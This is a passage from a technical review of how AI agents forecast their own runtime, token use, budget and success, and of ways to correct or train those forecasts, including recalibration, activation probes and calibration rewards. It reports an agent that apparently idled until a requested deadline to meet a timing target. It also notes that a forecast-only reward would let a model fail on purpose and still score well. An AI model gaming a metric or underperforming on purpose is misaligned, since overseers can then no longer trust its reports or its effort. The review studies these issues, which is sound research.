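| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6× |

All three agents had the same median forecast, although Sol typically finished in less than half the time Fable took. Like the success forecasts of strong and weak models, these forecasts seem to depend more on the task than on which model will do it. They still rose roughly in proportion to actual runtime, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones.

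Earlier models could hardly do even that. In a preliminary study where agents had to rebuild programs from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast about an hour and a half for most programs. Opus looked well calibrated because it took 85 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. But on tasks Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

The models estimate that they will be faster than people, but they often underestimate how much faster. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would need, Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so the models apparently don't just repeat how long people take. For rebuilding a program called LuaJIT, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person.

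### Estimating the time afterwards

Estimating the length of a finished run is much easier, because the record of the run usually contains timestamps. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were off by a typical factor of 1.07 when it could read the record. Without the timestamps and other time cues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Astra and Fable.

The errors were largest on short exam questions. Without those, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. Estimates may be better for longer tasks because the agent can still see from the record how much it did. In 29 of 46 cases without time cues, Astra at first gave no number, and the researchers asked again for its best guess. When the agents had a tool that reported the elapsed time, all their estimates were almost exact.

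### Working for a requested time

For the third skill, the researchers told each agent to work on a task for a stated period. They ran each task three separate times, and the longest requested period was typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Typical error | Runs within 5% of the request | Increase in runtime for a 16-fold longer request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.18× | 63% | 12.1-fold |
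| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.77× | 39% | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.86× | 4% | 1.9-fold |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, so it ran over when asked to spend a short time and stopped early when asked to spend a long time. It had a clock but often checked it too late. In one run, the researchers asked it to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before checking the time and answered after 15 minutes. When the researchers swapped the agent software between Fable and Astra, each model behaved much as it had before, so most of the difference between them came from the models.

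Astra matched requested runtimes far more accurately than it forecast runtimes. An agent can match a requested runtime without forecasting, by checking the clock repeatedly and stopping when the time is up. Even a program that answered immediately and then slept until the deadline would get a perfect timing score.

Some of Astra's runs came close to this. The researchers read the records of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time, excluding the exam questions. In 11, the agent was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which can be useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then slept, which added nothing to the answer.

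Even when an agent keeps working, the extra time may not improve the result. Astra worked about 12 times longer on the longest requests than on the shortest, but its score rose on only 23 percent of tasks and stayed the same on 64 percent. If the shortest and longest runs are treated as two points on a performance profile, the line between them is flat for most tasks. On other tasks, stopping early lowered the score. Fable scored 36 percent on one computer-use task when the researchers asked for 15 minutes, and 100 percent when they asked for an hour. The researchers ran each request only once, however, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

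### Forecasting tokens

A forecast in tokens avoids the problem of unknown hardware, and it matters to users because companies charge by the token. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models forecast their token use on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models could inspect the project before answering. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate its use. Two older Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task.

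Agents that overestimate their time may underestimate their tokens because they overlook rereading. An agent calls the language model many times during a task, and each call normally processes the whole conversation again. If the first call reads *L* tokens and every call adds *g* tokens to the conversation, then *K* calls read

*KL* + *gK*(*K* − 1) / 2

tokens in total. With *L* at 5,000 and *g* at 2,000, a run of 20 calls reads 480,000 tokens and a run of 40 reads 1,760,000. The second run has twice as many calls but reads 3.7 times as much. Companies charge less for rereading, but it was still the largest part of the bill when Bai and colleagues analysed Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs.

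Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a separate program that takes rereading into account. It describes each part of a run by three numbers: the number of calls *n*, the growth of the conversation *g*, and the remaining tokens *b* after subtracting *n* times the part's starting length. If part B follows part A, their calls simply add up, and so does their growth. The remaining tokens for the two together are

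*b*A + *b*B + *g*A × *n*B

The last term counts the text that A added, which each of B's calls must reread. If A added 20,000 tokens and B makes 15 calls, this rereading uses another 300,000 tokens.

TokenCast learns to predict these numbers from recorded runs, using decision trees. After each call it updates the forecast from facts such as the length of the last input and how many calls have passed without progress. Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs by six models and tested the program on tasks it had not trained on. They compared it with the agent's own forecasts and with a constant forecast, the median of past runs. These are the average errors for GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, in tokens:

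| Time of forecast | Quantity forecast | Median of past runs | Agent's own forecast | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Whole task | 179,000 | 152,000 | 144,000 |
| Before a call | That call | 74 | 71 | 65 |
| During a call | That call | 80 | 80 | 39 |
| After a call | Rest of the task | 130,000 | 126,000 | 80,000 |

Before the task, the agent's forecast was 15 percent more accurate than the constant forecast. After a call, when the agent also had the record of its work so far, its forecast was only 3 percent more accurate. TokenCast's advantage over the constant forecast grew from 20 to 38 percent. The early part of a coding run therefore contains useful evidence about how many tokens the rest will need, but GPT-5.4 made little use of it in its own forecasts. Monitors trained on thousands of runs found almost no evidence there about whether one attempt would do better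 than another at the same task.

The agents also gave ranges meant to contain the actual token use 90 percent of the time. On a set of tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the ranges the agents gave before starting contained it only 53 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for TokenCast.

TokenCast had an advantage here because it had trained on similar tasks and the researchers had adjusted its ranges using past results. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 47 percent higher than the agents' own, but after training on 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15 percent lower. Even on familiar tasks, records helped little before a run began. Across all the models and test collections, TokenCast's forecasts at that point were on average 2 percent less accurate than those of the best alternative method.

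### Forecasting the remaining budget

A user who has set a limit needs to know whether the agent can finish within it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own run so far at every turn. Each time, the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that required searching for information, coding, and managing a simulated warehouse with a budget of money, time and storage space.

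If the true remaining amount *R* lies inside the range, the score is

1 − (high − low) / *R*

with a minimum of 0. A range that misses *R* also scores 0. If 10,000 tokens remain, a range of 9,000 to 12,000 scores 0.7, while a range of 5,000 to 15,000 scores 0 because it is too wide to be useful.

On successful coding runs, the ranges contained the true amount 6.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-235B, the lowest rate, and 44.3 percent of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, the highest. On all four kinds of task, every model underestimated the remaining budget more often than it overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

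These late warnings could still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Restarting coding runs early had solved fewer tasks than continuing them, but here the saved tokens were not meant for another attempt.

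Training improved the ranges only partly. After Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained on the box-pushing puzzle, 47 percent of its ranges contained the true amount, up from 10.5 percent. Training it to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide raised the share above 90 percent, but the midpoints were then typically off by 170 percent of the true amount.

### What a clock or a log can solve

With a clock, an agent can measure how much time has passed, calculate its current speed and stop at a deadline. Suppose it has made 20 calls in 10 minutes, or one every 30 seconds. If it needs 10 more calls, it should finish in about 5 minutes, and if it needs 40, it should finish in about 20 minutes. The agent still has to estimate how many more calls it needs, because the clock can't measure that.

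A user can also correct a steady bias with a log of past runs. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times the actual runtime, so a user could divide them by three. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this would reduce Sol's typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6. The remaining error varies from forecast to forecast, so no single correction factor can remove it.

A better forecaster could reduce the scatter only up to a point, because the same agent can do very different amounts of work on the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every problem, and on average the largest run used about twice as many tokens as the smallest. If half of an agent's runs take 10 minutes and half take 20, a forecast of 14 minutes will be wrong by a factor of about 1.4 every time. The agent needs evidence from the current run to make a better forecast.

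To judge whether more time would improve its answer, an agent needs a log of how good its answers were after different amounts of work, which is a performance profile. With only a clock and a log of durations, Astra could work for almost exactly an hour without knowing whether its result had stopped improving after five minutes.

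## Correcting a language model's picture of its own abilities

A user with a log of a model's past runs can correct its forecasts without changing the model. With more data or more access, a developer can replace the forecasts with measured success rates, read the network's internal activity, or train the model to forecast better. Changing only the prompt has had mixed results. Including a record of earlier contracts in the prompt helped some models but not GPT 4.1, and asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its forecasts for good and bad patches by almost the same amount.

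### Recalibrating forecasts from a record

Suppose a coding agent has attempted 200 tasks. It forecast a 0.9 chance of success on half and 0.7 on the rest. Recalibration replaces each forecast with the agent's actual success rate on the tasks that received that forecast.

| Original forecast | Tasks | Successes | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

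The average forecast falls from 0.80 to 0.50, which matches the agent's success rate, and the Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.24. But the AUROC stays at 0.60 because the correction doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

The same is true of the Platt scaling curve, one version of which converts a forecast *p* into

corrected forecast = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*as* + *b*))), where *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

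With *a* = 0.60 and *b* = −0.92, this gives the corrected forecasts in the table. As long as *a* is positive, a higher *p* always gives a higher result, so the curve can't change the ranking.

Recalibration can still improve decisions. If each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, an agent that trusts its original forecasts accepts all 200 tasks and breaks even. With the corrected forecasts, it accepts only the first 100 and earns $20. An agent that knew which tasks it could do would earn $100.

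A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses information that the forecast lacks, such as the type of task. Suppose a model forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on database tasks but completes 30 percent of them, and forecasts 0.7 on web page tasks but completes 80 percent. Correcting all the forecasts with a single rising curve would still rank the database tasks first, but correcting each type separately would rank the web page tasks first.

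Each correction needs to be based on enough outcomes. A measured success rate of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 15 with ten.

A correction learned on one kind of task can fail badly on another. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model on recorded outcomes to estimate whether a first model's answers were right. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on questions like those in the record, but averaged 0.24 on six other sets of questions. For a version trained with a different scoring formula, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.33.

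Replacing the model also makes a correction out of date. On the command-line tasks in OpenThoughts-TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 percentage points. Tmax-9B is the same model after further training. Subtracting 38 points from its forecasts would give an average forecast of 39 percent, but it succeeded 55 percent of the time.

A user can check a correction by fitting it to the older part of the log and scoring it on the newer part. The corrected forecasts should have a better Brier score than a constant forecast of the agent's success rate. If they don't, the original forecasts contained too little information to be worth correcting.

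### A measured table of success rates

An agent can also look up how often the model has succeeded on similar tasks with a given amount of computation, instead of using the model's forecasts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on three collections of maths questions at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The model attempted each question five times, and only its most common answer was scored. The prices are for each whole test set.

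| Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), 1,319 questions | 90.0%, $0.39 | 93.3%, $0.82 | 94.4%, $2.14 |
| Harder maths (MATH), 5,000 questions | 86.6%, $4.00 | 91.4%, $11.78 | 92.0%, $40.00 |
| AIME 2025, 30 questions | 40.0%, $0.07 | 83.3%, $0.49 | 93.3%, $1.74 |

Each row is a performance profile, with three reasoning settings in place of computation times. On MATH, going from low to medium gives 240 more right answers for $7.78, or about 3 cents each. Going from medium to high gives only 30 more for $28.22, or 94 cents each. On AIME, the same step gives three more right answers at 42 cents each. If a right answer is worth 50 cents, the agent should use the medium setting for MATH and the high setting for AIME. But the AIME figures come from only 30 questions, so another set of problems could easily reverse the choice for AIME.

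A router is a program that assigns each question to a model or a setting. With a table that covers several models, a router would send the school maths to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model that scored 94.5 percent for $0.43. This matches the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at a fifth of the price.

IRT-Router, a system published in 2025, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty instead of sorting questions into types. The approach comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, it saved little money on MATH, where it sent 94 percent of the questions to the most expensive setting and scored 92.0 percent for $38.60. They were comparing it with their own router, and IRT-Router's developers might have tuned it better.

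A larger table needs more data. With ten types of task and three settings, getting 100 runs in each cell takes 3,000 runs. The table becomes inaccurate if the tasks within a type become harder, or if the company that runs the model updates it. An agent that always uses the setting with the best record may not notice such changes at the other settings, because it gets no new results for them. It can guard against this by running a small share of tasks at a randomly chosen setting. On new tasks, choosing settings from the table should work better than using the best single setting for every task.

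### Reading the model's internal activity

A table gives the same forecast for every question of the same type. Researchers can distinguish between these questions by looking inside the network. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers, in this case whether the model will answer correctly. Researchers apply it after the model has processed the question but before the model starts to answer. Fitting a probe does not change the model.

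Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. They recorded a model's activations on thousands of trivia questions and marked its answers. They then averaged the activations over the questions it got right, *μ*₁, and over those it got wrong, *μ*₀. With *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ and *m* halfway between the two averages, a new question with activations *h* scores

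score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and *m* is (2.5, 3). A question with activations (4, 3) scores (1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 0.9. A positive score means the question's activations are closer to the average for right answers than to the average for wrong ones. Platt scaling can turn the score into a probability.

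They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a classifier that saw only the text of the question, in numerical form, and learned from the same trivia results. The other was the model's own stated confidence. These are the average AUROCs across the six models:

| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
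| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The text classifier was slightly better on trivia, but the probe was better on four of the five unfamiliar kinds of question. Training the probe on 160 trivia questions was enough for good results, and training it on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of more than 48,000. On GSM8K, which needs several steps of reasoning, the probe's performance was close to chance however many trivia questions it was trained on.

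Probes trained on maths problems can predict success on maths. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes to labelled answers from each dataset and got AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 on MATH and 0.63 to 0.78 on GSM8K. The probes transferred unevenly between datasets. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.79 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH itself. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting, the figures were 0.66 and 0.86. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on programming.

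They also report that probes get worse as a model reasons for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC over three collections fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one. Most of that fall came from AIME 2025, where the model got 28 of the 30 problems right at the high setting, so the AUROC depended on only two failures. On MATH, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. The fall from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) is better evidence. Some decline is plausible, because the longer a model reasons, the more the result depends on text it has not yet generated.

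### Choosing a model with probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that uses one probe for each model or setting. If *p*ᵢ is the predicted chance that option *i* succeeds and *c*ᵢ is its average price, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the router chooses the option with the highest value of

*p*ᵢ − *λc*ᵢ

where *λ* controls how much price matters. With *λ* at 0.1, an option with a 0.90 chance of success and a price of 0.2 scores 0.88. It beats one with a 0.95 chance and a price of 1, which scores 0.85.

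On MATH, the router scored 92.1 percent for $12.56, about 70 percent less than the $40 it cost to score 92.0 percent with GPT-OSS-20B's high setting. But anyone with the measured table could have saved as much by always using the medium setting, which scored 91.4 percent for $11.78. Compared with that, the probes added about 35 right answers for another 78 cents, which is good value but a much smaller achievement than a 70 percent saving.

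On GSM8K, the router did no better than always using the small specialist model. On AIME, it matched the high setting's accuracy at about a third lower cost, but this is weak evidence because there were only 30 problems and several values of *λ* to choose from in hindsight. A router with perfect foresight would have scored 95.7 percent on MATH for $6.44, so more accurate probes could still bring large gains.

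A probe needs activations, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. A new version of the model needs a new probe, because the same activations may no longer mean the same thing. A probe applied only to the question gives every attempt the same score, so it can't identify an attempt that is going badly.

### Whether the signal concerns the model itself

As with the P(IK) forecast, a probe might detect only how hard a question is for anyone. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on the AMC problems, whose difficulty for people is known from students' competition results. Probes predicted how hard the problems were for students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of that gap is probably noise, since the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem from only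 five attempts.

Even so, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, at every reasoning setting. The correlation between the probe's difficulty estimates and the students' scores also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned for longer. The activations therefore contain more than a measure of what people find hard. However, the extra information could be about what is hard for language models in general, which a comparison with students can't rule out.

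Comparing one model with another, as Kadavath and colleagues did, can test whether a model knows more about itself than an observer could learn from its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for predictions about a model's behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of its reply would be. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If Llama knew only what an observer could learn, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did.

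On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4 percent) than Llama predicted it (36.6 percent). More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often (35.4 percent) than its old behaviour (21.7 percent), though they had given it no examples of predicting the new behaviour.

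*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this kind of test. Two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither has special access to its own workings. Testing each model's predictions of the other rules out a simple difference in ability, but not this kind of difference. A stricter test would use a second model nearly identical to the first.

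Predicting a character is also very different from predicting success on a task. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its next word internally and then read off the property. That would work only for very short answers, and the models did fail on longer ones. They did no better than guessing the most common result when asked to predict the length of their response or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5 percent of the time.

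A similar test of probes would fit one probe to a model's own activations and another to a second model's activations on the same questions, and train both to predict which questions the first model answers correctly. If the first probe did no better than the second, it would probably be detecting how difficult the questions are in general. A router could still use that signal to decide which questions need an expensive model, but it would help little in choosing between two models with different strengths.

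### Rewarding accurate forecasts

The deepest change is to train the model itself to forecast. The training needs a reward that is highest when the stated probability is the true one. One example is the Brier reward that Hathidara used, 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². For a forecast of *c*, it equals 1 − (1 − *c*)² after a success (*Y* = 1) and 1 − *c*² after a failure (*Y* = 0). If the true probability of success is *p*, the average is

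*p*(1 − (1 − *c*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

The model can change only the last term, which is smallest when *c* = *p*.

A reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*| encourages exaggeration, although it looks just as reasonable. If *p* is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.52, while stating 1 gives 0.60.

Training only for accurate forecasts creates another problem, because a model can earn the full reward by failing on purpose and forecasting failure. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their reward, which they call RLCR, is

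*Y* − (*c* − *Y*)²

With an honest forecast, this averages *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. They point out that this doesn't hold for every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an answer that is certain to be wrong averages 0, which is higher than the average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right.

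They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining several facts. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only to be correct, and accuracy was about the same (62.1 and 63.0 percent). On maths, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Unlike recalibration, the training improved the ranking, raising the AUROC on the first set of questions from 0.50 to 0.69. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the calibration error was higher, at 0.21, but below the 0.46 from training for correctness alone. These figures are for confidence in an answer the model had just given.

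### Training an agent on the outcome of whole runs

In the household game, Hathidara applied the Brier reward to the confidence the agent stated at each step. The agent made six attempts at each of four tasks in every round of training. The credit for step *t* of attempt *i* was

(*Y*ᵢ − average *Y*) + (*r*ᵢₜ − average *r*)

where *r* is mostly the Brier reward and the averages are over the six attempts. If one attempt succeeds, it gets 0.83 from the first part and each of the others gets −0.17. If all six fail, the first part is zero for all of them, and the steps with the lowest confidence get the most credit. Such groups teach the model to lower its confidence in the whole task, but they can't teach it to tell a good attempt from a bad one. This may explain why the training mainly helped the model recognise which tasks it would fail.

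The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in the four versions of the method. Training that rewarded only the correct format left it at 0.43, so the improvement came from the reward for accuracy. However, much of the improvement was learning that success was rare. The agent succeeded on about 20 percent of its runs, but failed runs were longer, so only 5.7 percent of all steps were in successful runs. Average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054.

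The first three steps are a better test, because long runs don't dominate them. On these steps, a constant forecast would have scored 0.16, the untrained agent scored 0.23 and the trained agents scored 0.14 to 0.16. Among the 10 percent of these steps with the highest confidence, training raised the share that led to success from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent.

The trained agent also recognised difficult tasks sooner. In one check, the untrained agent gave a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks. Training raised the AUROC at that step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But after three steps, the untrained agent could rank whole tasks well. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about by then, it would have succeeded on 36 percent of them, and the trained agents would have done no better. The training is therefore most useful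 to someone who has to decide, before the agent starts work, whether to hand a task over.

The accuracy reward might not have caused the early gain on attempts at the same task in TextWorld, because an agent trained only on format made similar gains. Hathidara could not separate the two effects.

### Checking for a simpler explanation

Hathidara also trained models on recorded runs from the two games and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model stated its confidence at points in runs that an untrained copy had already completed. As in the live runs, the step number alone could predict the outcome, so Hathidara also predicted success from only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The table gives the AUROCs. For the two adjusted rows, Hathidara subtracted the part of the confidence that step number and length could predict.

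| Predictor | Household game | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained confidence | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Trained confidence | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Untrained confidence, adjusted | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Untrained model's token entropy | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

In the two games, the step number and output length predicted the outcome better than the trained forecasts did. But the trained forecasts still had some value after the adjustment, while the untrained ones were close to guessing. The WebShop result is the strongest, but it rests on only about 20 successful steps.

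The last row uses the untrained model's uncertainty about each token it generated. This measure needs no training, yet it predicted success in the household game better than the trained confidence did, and it kept most of its value after the same adjustment. A developer with access to token probabilities should try it before training a model to forecast. It can't simply be combined with the training, though, because training made the model more certain of its tokens in general, and the measure then did worse than guessing in TextWorld and WebShop.

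Having a reward mattered more than its exact form. On WebShop, six different rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with no reliable differences. One of the six, 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, encourages exaggerated forecasts, but these can still be in the right order, which is what AUROC measures.

Each live version in the household game took 2,880 attempts and about eight hours on one graphics processor. Hathidara trained each only once, so some of the differences between versions may be luck. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, improved slightly, from an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73, which could also be chance. Hathidara trained a separate model for each environment and did not test whether the forecasts carry over to another.

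A forecast trained on one mix of tasks may be wrong for another. For example, an agent that has learned to expect success 20 percent of the time will be too pessimistic if its tasks become easier. A tester can check for this by running the agent several times on each new task and comparing its forecasts at the same step of different attempts. The average forecast should match the new success rate, and the forecasts should be more accurate than both a constant forecast and one based on step number and output length. If the agent will use its forecasts to decide when to restart, they also need to be higher for successful attempts than for failed attempts at the same task.
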